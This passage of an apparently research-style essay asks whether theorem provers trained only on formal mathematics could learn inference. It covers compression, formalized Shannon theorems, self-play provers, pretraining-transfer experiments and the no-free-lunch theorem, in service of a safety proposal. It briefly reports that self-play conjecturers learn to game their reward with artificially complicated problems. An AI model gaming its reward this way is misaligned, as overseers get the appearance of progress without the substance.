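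### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities. With the biased coin, heads selects the lower 90% of the interval and tails selects the upper 10%. After heads and then tails, the interval runs from 0.81 to 0.9, and its width of 0.09 is the probability of that sequence. The encoder then sends enough binary digits to identify a number in the interval. A receiver with the same predictor can retrace the divisions and recover the flips.

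The predictor may change its forecast after every symbol, because the receiver has seen the same symbols. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, the code takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits for each symbol, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave that symbol after seeing the earlier ones. The total over all symbols is the loss that developers minimize when training a language model to predict text. According to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), the average code length is at most the sum of the source's entropy, the divergence between the source and the model, and 2 bits.

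It also works in the other direction. If a receiver can always split a message into codewords in only one way, the codeword lengths satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, $\sum 2^{-\text{length}} \le 1$, so each $2^{-\text{length}}$ can serve as a probability. The code for pairs above amounts to a forecast of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) uses this equivalence to generate new data from ordinary compression programs. In a discussion among Lean users, Filmus (2026) points out that the inequality is also interesting for infinitely many codewords, such as Peter Elias's universal codes for the natural numbers. Choosing one of those codes amounts to choosing a prior over all the natural numbers. (Kolmogorov complexity applies the same idea to computer programs.)

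So far the encoder has had the coin's bias as an input. Suppose it doesn't, and after $h$ heads in $n$ flips it forecasts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. This is the Bayesian forecast under a prior that treats every bias as equally likely. If 1,000 flips include 900 heads, the code takes about 474 bits. An encoder given the bias from the start takes about 469, so learning the bias adds only about five bits in total. To compress data from an unknown source well, a program has to learn about the source, which is why people read information theory as a theory of learning.

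The program still needs a suitable hypothesis class. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the same encoder uses about 1,005 bits, slightly more than writing the flips down. Its hypothesis class contains only coins with a fixed bias, so it can't exploit the pattern.

A neural prover that learns by predicting the text of proofs therefore learns to compress that text, whether the proofs are about entropy or about rings. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) cites a 2024 result that language models such as Llama 2 and Chinchilla, combined with arithmetic coding, clearly outperform the best lossless compressors on both text and images. This is encouraging evidence that the ability to compress can transfer to other kinds of data, but those models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the result is weak evidence about a network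 trained only on proofs.

### Shannon's theorems in proof assistants

Shannon's coding theorems give the limits of compression and transmission. Affeldt, Hagiwara and Sénizergues produced the first formal proofs of these theorems in *Formalization of Shannon's Theorems*, using the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). Their work grew into a library called infotheo.

The source coding theorem concerns a source that emits symbols independently, each with the same distribution $P$ over a finite alphabet. For any rate above $H(P)$ bits per symbol, there are codes with an arbitrarily small error probability. For any rate below $H(P)$, the error probability approaches 1 as the messages get longer.

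The proof depends on typical sequences, those whose probability is close to $2^{-nH(P)}$. In a long series, these sequences together have nearly all the probability, although there are only about $2^{nH(P)}$ of them. The encoder numbers the typical sequences and sends the number of the one that occurred. It sends a string of zeros for any other sequence, which the decoder gets wrong. Textbooks usually say that this works "for $n$ sufficiently large", but Affeldt and his coauthors had to give an explicit bound. For the biased coin and a tolerance of 0.1 bits per flip, their bound implies that 905 flips are enough for the typical sequences to have a total probability of at least 90%. There are fewer than $2^{515}$ of these sequences, so 515 bits can encode 905 flips with at most a 10% chance of error.

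Unlike the encoder that learned the coin's bias, this one learns nothing. Its designer needs $P$ to list the typical sequences. If $P$ is wrong and the coin really lands heads 80% of the time, almost every sequence it produces will be missing from the list.

The channel coding theorem makes similar assumptions about noise. A table gives the probability of each output for each input, and noise affects each symbol independently. The channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any distribution of inputs can produce. If the channel flips each bit with probability 0.1, its capacity is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits per transmitted bit. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but carries only a third of a bit per transmitted bit. The theorem guarantees that codes exist with rates arbitrarily close to 0.531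 and error rates arbitrarily close to zero. At rates above capacity, the error rate approaches 1. The proof averages the error over all possible encoders to show that at least one must be good, but doesn't identify which.

Later work formalizes more results but mostly keeps these assumptions. Hibon (2026), in *One Part of Shannon's Source Coding Theorem*, proves in Isabelle that the rate of a source code can't be lower than the source's entropy. Yan and colleagues give the first Lean proof of the rate-distortion theorem, which covers lossy compression. If errors in 10% of the biased coin's flips are acceptable, no bits are needed, because the decoder can always answer "heads". If only 5% are acceptable, the minimum is about 0.183 bits per flip. The theorem again assumes independent symbols, a finite alphabet and a known distribution. *Lean-QIT* (2026) adds coding theorems for quantum information.

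*A New Upper Bound on the Binary Deletion Channel Capacity* (2026), which concerns a channel that drops bits, comes closer to prediction. Part of its Lean proof tracks how a predictive filter changes when a bit is added to the front of the input. But the filter is a mathematical object in the proof, and nobody runs it on data.

Formal proofs in information theory can also consist mostly of arithmetic. *A weak Hellinger inequality for noisy Boolean channels* (2026) has about 500,000 lines of Lean, which an AI system generated from statements that people wrote. The proof is that long because Lean has to check every explicit calculation with rational numbers. A prover trained on it would get much more practice in arithmetic than in reasoning about noise.

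### Adding strings of bits

In $\mathbf{F}_2^n$, the set of strings of $n$ bits, addition works position by position without carrying, so 011 + 001 = 010. The sumset $A+A$ of a set $A$ contains all sums of two members of $A$. If $A$ is a subgroup, which here means a nonempty set closed under addition, $A+A$ is the same size as $A$. For other sets, $A+A$ can be much larger than $A$. For example, the ten strings of length 10 with a single 1, together with the string of zeros, form a set of 11 strings with 56 different sums.

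Katalin Marton's polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture is that a set that grows little when added to itself must resemble a subgroup. Gowers, Green and colleagues (2023), in *On a conjecture of Marton*, proved it by showing that if $|A+A| \le K|A|$, then $A$ can be covered by at most $2K^{12}$ cosets (shifted copies) of some subgroup $H$ no larger than $A$. For $K = 4$ this is $2^{25}$ cosets, compared with $2^{261}$ under Imre Ruzsa's original bound. Liao (2024), in *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in $\mathbb{F}_2^n$*, reduced the exponent from 12 to 9.

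There is nothing random in this statement. Gowers and colleagues introduce randomness by picking a member of $A$ uniformly. The entropy of this choice, $U_A$, is $\log|A|$, so entropy simply records the size of the set. (They use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) For two random variables $X$ and $Y$ they define the entropic Ruzsa distance

$$d[X;Y] = H[X'-Y'] - \tfrac12 H[X'] - \tfrac12 H[Y']$$

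where $X'$ and $Y'$ are independent copies of $X$ and $Y$. In $\mathbf{F}_2^n$ subtraction is the same as addition, so $U_A' - U_A'' $, the difference of two independent picks from $A$, always lies in $A+A$ and has entropy at most $\log|A+A|$. Therefore

$$d[U_A;U_A] \le \log|A+A| - \log|A| \le \log K$$

For example, the set {00, 01, 10} has a sumset of four strings. The distance is 0.390 bits, just under the bound of $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$.

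The main step is to show that for any $X$ and $Y$ there is a subgroup $H$ with $d[X;U_H] + d[Y;U_H] \le 11\,d[X;Y]$. Gowers and colleagues look for a pair $X_1, X_2$ that minimizes the distance between them plus a penalty for moving away from the original $X$ and $Y$. They then show that if the minimizing pair were a positive distance apart, another pair would give a smaller total. The first candidates for that other pair are sums such as $X_1 + \tilde X_2$, where $\tilde X_2$ is an independent copy of $X_2$, and conditioned variables such as $X_1$ given that $X_1 + \tilde X_2 = g$.

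If all these candidates fail, certain mutual informations must be small, so any two of the sums $U = X_1 + X_2$, $V = X_2 + \tilde X_1$ and $W = \tilde X_1 + X_1$ are nearly independent given the total $X_1 + X_2 + \tilde X_1 + \tilde X_2$. Every variable appears twice in $U+V+W$, so $U+V+W = 0$. If the pairs were exactly independent, the distance between $U$ and $V$ would be $H[W] - \frac12 H[U] - \frac12 H[V]$, and likewise for the other two pairs. The three distances would add up to zero, so each would be zero, and any two of the sums would make a better pair. A further lemma handles near independence. The minimizing pair must therefore be at distance zero, which is possible only for uniform distributions on cosets of a subgroup.

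To return to sets, the proof uses the fact that if $U_A$ is close to $U_H$, some coset of $H$ contains a large part of $A$. A standard covering lemma then bounds the number of cosets needed to cover all of $A$.

The conditioned variables have the same form as a posterior distribution for $X_1$ after learning the value of a sum, but nobody learns that value. When Gowers and colleagues condition on one of the three sums near the end of the proof, they choose whichever value gives the best result, which an observer can't do with data.

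The proof also relies on the inequality $H[X|Y] \le H[X]$. For the weather observer, this means that evidence doesn't increase uncertainty on average. In the proof, it implies that adding an independent variable never reduces entropy:

$$H[X+Y] \ge H[X+Y \mid Y] = H[X \mid Y] = H[X]$$

This is the entropy version of the obvious fact that $A+B$ is at least as large as $A$.

Volunteers formalized the theorem in Lean in three weeks, before Gowers and colleagues submitted the paper. For that project, Degenne defined conditional entropy for Markov kernels, which Mathlib also uses to construct its posterior. Applied to the weather posterior, his definition gives 0.875 bits of remaining uncertainty about today, or 0.607 in the natural-logarithm units Lean uses.

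The theorem implies that if a function $f$ on strings satisfies $f(x+y) = f(x)+f(y)$ for at least a fraction $1/K$ of all pairs, then $f$ agrees with a linear function on a fraction of inputs that is at least polynomial in $1/K$. Someone could use this to learn about an unknown function by testing random pairs, but the proof of the conjecture doesn't require any such test. A prover could therefore learn these entropy lemmas and use them to prove a difficult theorem without using them to predict anything.

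## Provers trained from axioms, and what formal training transfers

Mathlib's lemmas and Shannon's theorems give a good idea of what a prover would learn from, but only experiments on trained networks can show how that material affects them. A few researchers have trained provers without any human text, much as the safety proposals suggest. Others have trained language models on abstract symbols and then on ordinary text, to see whether the symbols made the text easier to learn.

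### A prover that sets its own problems

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) built an agent called Minimo that starts with only axioms. It works in dependent type theory, the kind of formal language Lean uses, where a proposition is a type and a proof is an object of that type. They tested it on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Its Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, began with random weights, so it had no prior information about what names in the axioms, such as "nat", meant.

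A random network writes gibberish, which makes it hard to get even one conjecture out of it. Poesia and colleagues let the network choose only among symbols that could legally come next. After "2 + 1 =", for example, only an expression for a natural number can follow. Every finished string is then a well-formed statement, though usually a false one. The rest is a loop:

1. The network writes 200 conjectures.
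2. A tree search looks for a proof of each one, with a limit of 1,000 expansions. The same network guides the search by giving a probability to each possible next step and estimating whether a position will lead to a proof.
3. A program extracts training examples from the searches.
4. The network trains on the examples and writes the next 200 conjectures.

In the first rounds the search proves only 10 to 20% of the conjectures, so successes alone would give the agent little to learn from. But a failed search often proves something else. An agent that tries to prove 2 + 1 = 0 will fail but may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which Minimo then treats as if it had been the goal. This technique, called hindsight relabeling, yields hundreds of true statements with their proofs. Agents trained without it gradually came to propose only easy conjectures.

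Minimo measures a conjecture's difficulty by the probability that its current network assigns to the steps of the proof. It labels the least probable tenth of its proofs "hard" and the most probable half "trivial", and it tries to generate hard conjectures. In the last section's terms, it looks for proofs that the network compresses badly, and training improves how well the network compresses them.

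After five rounds, the agents were proving longer theorems of their own:

| Domain | Average proof, first round | Average proof, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group theory | 2.67 steps | 5 steps | 4 steps | 9 steps |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 steps | 4.21 steps | 5 steps | 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 steps | 3.35 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |

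They also got better at human-chosen theorems that never appeared in training. These were 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people Lean by having them prove facts about the natural numbers. Only the final arithmetic agent could prove that $\text{succ}(n) + m = \text{succ}(n + m)$, where succ adds one. Proving this requires induction on $m$ rather than $n$.

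Minimo stores no lemmas, so it must start every proof from the axioms, and it makes its conjectures harder mostly by making them longer. In group theory, where $e$ is the identity element, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$ then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$, which is true but uninteresting. Mathlib's definition of the posterior rests on thousands of lines of earlier lemmas, far beyond an agent whose longest proof has 11 steps. Minimo is good evidence that a network can learn to prove things without any world knowledge, but it did not reach probability theory, the part of mathematics that causes the worry.

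### Self-play since Minimo

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of missing lemmas. Its agent also starts with only axioms and an inference rule, but it reuses the theorems it discovers as steps in later proofs. According to *Direct cognition problem* (2026), the agent selects these theorems by how well they generalize and how hard they would be to rediscover. Ota and colleagues also set out to test whether supplying the theorems as lemmas helps language models find proofs.

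It is hard to say whether self-play from axioms could ever reach probability theory. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) models theorems as a graph that links two theorems if every prover in some class has about the same success rate on both. In one version, the conjecturer is a random walk along these links, and the first result assumes that the walk satisfies a connectivity condition. If something like that condition fails between elementary set theory and measure theory, an agent that moves in small steps might never get from one to the other.

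Most later systems avoid the problem by starting from a language model. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes STP, a system by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma in which one language model proposes statements slightly too hard for the prover, also a language model, which practises on them and on an original set of theorems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics even when the starting statements are diverse. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), by Bailey, Wen and colleagues including Dong and Ma, argues that in long runs the conjecturer learns to exploit its reward by proposing artificially complicated problems. Minimo's last group theory conjecture looks like an early case of this.

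Their remedy is to have the model also act as a guide, scoring each proposed problem by how relevant it is to unsolved target problems and how clean and natural it is. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems in Lean than a model with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts at each problem. But a language model's sense of what is natural presumably comes from human writing, so a prover that had seen only axioms would need to acquire that sense in some other way to use the same remedy.

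Human mathematics can also enter a prover's training through the problems it practises on. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, practised on some 80 million problems produced by automated formalization, which translates ordinary mathematical text into formal statements. For a hard problem, it then did further reinforcement learning on variants of that problem. AlphaGeometry is closer to a prover trained from axioms alone. Poesia and colleagues write that it trained entirely on synthetic data derived from the axioms of geometry, but that it depends on a solver built for that field.

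The best results now come from general-purpose language models. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) puts such models in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, Lean returns the errors, and after a rejected attempt the model summarizes its progress and continues. With GPT-5.5, the loop solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and eight problems listed as open in a public collection of conjectures. Even the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 of 100 advanced algebra problems in this loop, compared with a published score of 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean.

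*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Seed-Prover as specialized provers that developers distilled from frontier language models and then trained for Lean. These leading provers therefore already had a great deal of world knowledge when their training in formal proof began, so none of them tests the safety proposal.

A small observation by Breen and colleagues suggests this would be hard to avoid even with a narrower training set. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released on April 30, 2025, still uses a lemma name that Mathlib marked as outdated on March 3. A network trained only on Mathlib would therefore contain evidence of when its data was collected. If it later received a newer copy of the library, it could in principle infer that time had passed and that someone had been renaming parts of the library.

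### The Natural Number Game with the names removed

Removing the names is one way to keep such clues out, as one of the LessWrong commenters suggested for computer code. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tested how much current models depend on names. Its Obfuscated Natural Number Game keeps the logical structure of the Lean version of the game but replaces the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems, such as "add" and "succ", with random strings. The model gets the renamed definitions, the earlier theorems and a short list of basic tactics. It can't use Mathlib or Lean's more powerful automation.

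The test has 68 problems and six noise levels $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. At level $\lambda$, a program replaces each character of a name with probability $\lambda^{2.5}$, and it inserts and deletes characters at lower rates. At $\lambda = 0.4$ this affects about one character in ten, so most names are still readable. At $\lambda = 1$ nothing is left of them. Li ran five models five times on every problem at every level and then tested whether accuracy and response time varied with the noise. A small p-value means that differences as large as the observed ones would be unlikely if the names made no difference:

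| Model | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

All five models took longer without the names, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became less accurate. The other three, which Li classes as reasoning models, showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Li concludes that these three can find proofs from the logical structure alone.

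This conclusion slightly overstates the results. With five runs per level, the test could easily miss a small drop, and GPT-5's p-value of 0.0863 is not far from the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the extra time may come from handling longer input and output rather than from reasoning, since a random string of Unicode characters probably takes more tokens to read and write than "add". Li also points out that a model could recognize the natural numbers by their structure and translate the strings back, although none of the models visibly tried to. Oddly, a partly scrambled name sometimes did more harm than a fully random one.

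Still, the results are encouraging for stripping names from a prover's training data, because the stronger models took longer but lost little or no accuracy. However, all five models had already learned mathematics from text that included the names. Minimo is the only system here that learned without knowing what any name meant, and it produced only very short proofs.

### From one formal subject to another

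If training on proofs produced a general reasoning ability, it would be easiest to see in a neighbouring formal subject, where provers trained in Lean have had mixed success. *PhysProver* (2026) describes a prover that was trained further on formal physics problems and then tested on 244 mathematics statements, with 16 tries at each. Overall it did about as well as before or better, but the gains varied by category, and its score fell on problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

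In the opposite direction, *Lean4Physics* (2025) tested mathematics-trained provers on college-level physics problems in Lean. General-purpose models usually did better, particularly in thermodynamics. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B did solve one problem that no other model solved, apparently by using methods from mathematics, such as following the intermediate steps of an informal solution and making several attempts. Breen and colleagues found a similar pattern on theorems of quantum mechanics, where a general-purpose model with access to Lean's tools beat the specialized provers by a wide margin. They add that training for Lean makes models worse at other things, such as using external tools and working with people.

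This apparently weak transfer may be due more to forgetting than to the effects of training on proofs. These provers started as language models and lost some of their broader abilities as they were specialized. A prover that starts with no knowledge of the world has no such abilities to lose, so networks trained on formal data first are a better comparison.

### Sorting and brackets before text

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained networks in that order. They began with procedural data, which is synthetic data from very simple algorithms, and went on to ordinary data. The procedural tasks were of four kinds:

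- transforming a random sequence, for example by sorting it, reversing it or removing duplicates
- tracking a stack, a memory in which a program can add or remove only the top item, and listing what remains at the end
- continuing a sequence of balanced brackets
- predicting the next state of Rule 110, a cellular automaton that updates a row of bits by a fixed rule

In the smallest experiments, a two-layer network moved directly from one of these tasks to a different abstract task. One target task gave the network 30 pairs of symbols and asked for the partner of one symbol. Earlier training on brackets raised accuracy on this task from about 10% to 98%. The benefit vanished when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the training sequences, which keeps the symbols but destroys their order. It also mostly vanished when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. So the network had learned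 something fairly specific, rather than just a convenient scale for its weights.

They then moved to real data: web text, documented computer code, and mathematics problems in ordinary notation. Networks trained first on 2.1 million procedural tokens, equal to between 0.1 and 0.3% of the real data, beat networks trained on the real data alone. They reached the same loss with 55% of the text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics, though the mathematics figure required 10.4 million procedural tokens. Using more procedural tokens wasn't always better. The advantage persisted in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and with up to 10.5 billion tokens of data.

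The layers that produced the gains differed by type of data. A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Jiang and colleagues copied only one kind of layer from the procedural network and reset the other to random values. The attention layers gave most of the benefit for code without comments, while the MLP layers did so for natural language, where copying them alone cut the text needed from 55% to 42%. Documented code and mathematics problems, which mix language with symbols, did best when both kinds were copied. The result for language is puzzling because researchers generally think MLP layers store facts, and the procedural data contained none.

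The 55% figure is a concern for a safety case that relies on ignorance. Jiang and colleagues point out that a few lines of code can generate all the procedural data, so it can't contain information about English or about people. Yet after training on it, the network needed little more than half as much text to predict human writing equally well. A prover that knew nothing about the world could also learn about it quickly, though the experiment doesn't establish that formal proofs would have the same effect as sorting.

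### How specific the benefit is, and how long it lasts

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) followed up with the stack task in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*. They trained models of 135 and 360 million parameters briefly on the task, for about 1% of the total tokens, then on billions of tokens of educational web text, and then on questions that take several steps to answer, such as "In which country was the director of this film born?" On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, the smaller model gained 3.9 points on a 100-point scale.

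Nearly all of the improvement was on these chained questions. There was no consistent gain on questions that compare two separate facts. The models with the stack phase were also no better at predicting text in general, and the larger one was slightly worse, so the usual measure of language modeling would not have shown the improvement.

Small changes to the abstract task mattered a great deal. Shinnick and colleagues kept the same input sequences but had each removal take out the oldest item instead of the newest, which turns the stack into a queue. Models trained on the queue did worse on the questions than models that had skipped the abstract phase. It isn't obvious from the two tasks why the stack should help with chained questions and the queue shouldn't, so it is risky to guess what a network will gain from proofs based on their subject matter.

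The benefit was largest when the stack phase came first, smaller when it interrupted the training on text, and absent when it came last. When it came first, the advantage remained at every later checkpoint, even after billions of tokens of text. The safety proposals would use the same order, with a prover learning mathematics first and encountering the world afterwards, if at all. Today's leading provers learn in the opposite order, so their weak transfer to physics is little reassurance that a prover trained on mathematics first would also transfer weakly. On the other hand, an ignorant prover would spend all of its training on formal data, rather than 1% of it, and nobody in this line of work has tried a proportion close to that.

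### Formal derivations before English

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used data that is much closer than sorting and stacks to what a prover trains on. They collected 247 rules of inference from propositional logic, Aristotelian term logic and first-order logic, and wrote a program that builds derivations backwards from a conclusion. To reach "Q or P", for example, the program can use constructive dilemma, which needs the premises "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". It can then derive each premise from further premises, and so on. The network receives the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and has to produce the next step. The program also copies each derivation with different symbols, so that the network can't rely on particular letters.

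After about 2.5 billion tokens of this, they discarded the parts of the network tied to the logical symbols, attached new ones for English and trained the model, which has 254 million parameters in total, on about 100 billion tokens of web text. They compared it with models that had started from brackets, from sorting and similar algorithms, or from random weights. On 17 tasks in areas such as morphology and reading comprehension, the final average accuracies were:

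| Start | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Formal derivations | 87.4% |
| Brackets | 80.3% |
| Random weights | 77.3% |
| Sorting and similar algorithms | 76.8% |

The model trained first on derivations needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text to reach 80% than the one that started from random weights. This is the best available evidence that training on formal proof helps with something outside mathematics.

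The size of the effect is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with an abstract start reached 80%, which could exclude tasks where the ordinary model did best. Their algorithmic model also received more than a thousand times the dose that worked well for Jiang and colleagues, who had found that a larger dose isn't always better. This may partly explain the model's poor result.

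The effect on prediction was much smaller. Perplexity, the usual measure, is 2 raised to the average number of bits the model needs to encode a token. It fell from 11.183 with random weights to 11.074 with derivations, or from about 3.48 to 3.47 bits per token. It was also 11.074 with brackets. The gap was clearer within the first billion tokens, which is probably the better guide to how a prover would do with little data about the world. Even so, these results suggest that derivations mainly helped the network handle structure, such as keeping track of which symbol stands for what. Judging how strongly evidence supports a conclusion is a different skill, and none of the 17 tasks appears to have been chosen to measure it.

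### Isolating probability

None of these experiments used proofs about probability. The derivations come from logic, in which a conclusion follows from its premises. Most of the procedural tasks have one correct answer that the network can compute from the input. Even Rule 110 is the same in every example, so a network can learn it once and never has to infer from the data which rule is in force. The weather observer makes exactly that kind of inference. Networks trained on random programs or invented datasets also practise it, but without proving anything.

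The comparisons also have the wrong baseline for this purpose. They compare a network with abstract training to one that starts from random weights or from another abstract task. This can show whether formal data in general helps a network learn faster, which on balance it probably does, but not whether a prover would learn more slowly if probability were removed from its training set. All the larger models were also later trained on real text, so it is hard to tell whether abstract training improved their general ability to learn or only gave them a head start in English.

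Experiments that moved small networks directly from one abstract task to another avoid the complication with text. Shinnick and colleagues ran such experiments on a four-layer network with about 12.7 million parameters, which takes little compute to train by current standards. The weather test described at the outset, which compares training on probability with training on algebra, could use the same set-up.

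Training separate networks on Mathlib's general lemmas and on exercises with numbers would be worthwhile, because the stack and the queue turned out to be so different. If the forecasts improved only with training on the exercises, developers could leave the exercises out and keep the lemmas.

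## The no-free-lunch theorem: why rules of inference need assumptions

Even if a prover trained on probability theory contained inference machinery, it couldn't make a forecast from data alone. One reason is David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, best known from his 1996 papers. It shows that if every way the world could be has the same weight, all learning algorithms do equally badly on cases they have not seen. The theorem doesn't show that no general method of learning can exist, though some people read it that way. If it did, a prover could not pick up such a method from mathematics, and this part of the safety worry would disappear.

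### Eight labelings

Suppose three objects each have a label of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labelings, from 000 to 111. A predictor sees the first two labels and guesses the third. If it sees 1 and 1, only 110 and 111 remain, and they differ in the third label. Whatever the predictor answers, it is right under one and wrong under the other. The same happens after 00, 01 and 10. If all eight labelings have equal weight, every predictor is therefore wrong half the time on average, whether it predicts that patterns will continue, predicts that they will break or ignores the data.

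Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the general version. A learning situation $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over objects and their labels. An algorithm $A$ gets a sample $S$ of $n$ labeled objects, fewer than there are in total, and returns a rule for labeling the others. Let $e(A, S, \mathcal{D})$ be the error rate of that rule on objects outside the sample. Averaging first over the samples from each situation, and then over all situations with uniform weight, gives

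$$\text{avg}_{\mathcal{D}}\;\text{avg}_{S}\; e(A, S, \mathcal{D}) = \frac12$$

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that he leaves out the objects in the sample because an algorithm's ability to reproduce its training set could make the results misleading.

Something similar holds for predictions made day by day. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm is right every day in one history, wrong on one day in three histories, wrong on two days in three histories, and wrong every day in one history, because for a given algorithm each sequence of hits and misses corresponds to exactly one history.

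The theorem depends on how errors are scored. Measured by code length, as in the last section, a forecast of 3/4 scores 0.415 bits if it is right and 2 bits if it is wrong. With equal weights that averages 1.21 bits, while a forecast of 1/2 always gets 1 bit. The algorithms are no longer equivalent, and the best one always forecasts 1/2, never learning from the data.

Now change the weights. Give 000 and 111 a prior probability of 1/4 each, and the other six labelings 1/12 each. After 1 and 1, the probability that the third label is also 1 becomes

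$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = \frac34$$

After the labels 1 and 0, the probability stays at 1/2, because the two remaining labelings have equal weight. Bayes' theorem is the same under both sets of weights, so the change from 1/2 to 3/4 comes entirely from the prior.

### What equal weights assume

Equal weights are an extreme assumption, although they look neutral. If the first 999 of a thousand objects were all labeled one, the probability that the last is also labeled one would still be 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues, who replied to Wolpert in 1995 that such a distribution defines a universe in which learning is impossible. For an endless series of labels, this distribution is the fair coin of Borel's law, so anyone who adopts it is certain in advance that the share of ones will tend to 1/2. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz adds that they are certain no program could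 generate the series.

Wolpert replied to this sort of criticism that, for any two algorithms, as many priors favour the first as the second, so the users of an algorithm have to show that their prior is the right one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting all priors equally makes the disputed assumption again, this time about priors, and that Wolpert gives no good reason for it. This seems right, and without that assumption there is no basis for calling all algorithms equivalent.

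A weaker result doesn't need any weights. For every algorithm that takes only data, there is a situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. For example, whatever label a predictor gives a third object after seeing two labelled 1, the third object could have the other label. Hilary Putnam used the same idea in 1963 for endless sequences. If every outcome is the opposite of what a prediction program predicts, that program is always wrong, but another program can compute the sequence and so predict it perfectly. No amount of training on mathematics would produce a predictor that avoids this problem.

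### Hume's argument

David Hume raised the philosophical version of this problem in 1739, when he asked what entitles people to conclude from past cases that the next one will be similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* illustrates his argument with bread. The step from "all bread so far has been nourishing" to "the next piece will be" assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume recognized two kinds of argument for such a principle. A demonstrative argument can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and the next piece could be poisonous without contradiction. A probable argument, which relies on experience, would have to assume the principle it is meant to support.

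Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the first half of this argument. That half applies to everything a prover can prove, because the theorems of probability theory are true under all eight labelings and so can't rule out any labeling.

But Hume was asking whether we have reasons for such conclusions. He agreed that people draw them, and he attributed this to custom, a habit that forms as similar cases repeat. He even suggested that the habit might be less prone to error than reasoning. A network can also come to expect patterns to continue without any proof that they will. For the safety of a prover, the habit matters more than its justification, and Hume's argument doesn't limit which habits a network can acquire.

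### Carnap's logic of induction

In the middle of the twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap tried to turn induction into a branch of logic. He rejected giving every labeling equal weight, because that amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". He preferred to give equal weight to each possible number of ones, and to divide that weight equally among the labelings with that number. For three objects, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 get 1/4 each, so 000 and 111 get 1/4 each and the other six labelings get 1/12 each. This is the prior that led to 3/4. His method also gives the forecast $(h+1)/(n+2)$ that the encoder in the last section used for a coin of unknown bias.

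So there are two ways to be even-handed, and they give different forecasts. Carnap later described a family of rules, one for each value of a parameter $\lambda$ that logic does not determine. After $h$ ones among $n$ objects, the probability that the next label is a one is $(h + \lambda/2)/(n + \lambda)$. If the first two labels are ones, this probability is 3/4 for $\lambda = 2$, 1 for $\lambda = 0$, and almost 1/2 for a very large $\lambda$.

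Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that every calculus of induction has a gap of this kind. The eight labelings have the same deductive relations to one another, since each contradicts the other seven. A measure of support that depends only on deductive relations must therefore support them equally, which again gives 1/8 each.

Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't get around this. Norton's example is an art thief who is in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. If the police learn that the thief is in an Atlantic port, which excludes Pittsburgh, giving each remaining city equal weight makes the probability of Boston 1/3. If they instead give equal weight to each hideout, and find ten in Boston, thirty in New York and ten in Philadelphia, the probability of Boston is 1/5. Norton shows that in any nontrivial calculus of this kind, some series of finer divisions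 will keep changing the answer. Somebody has to decide where to stop, for reasons that the calculus doesn't contain.

### Green and grue

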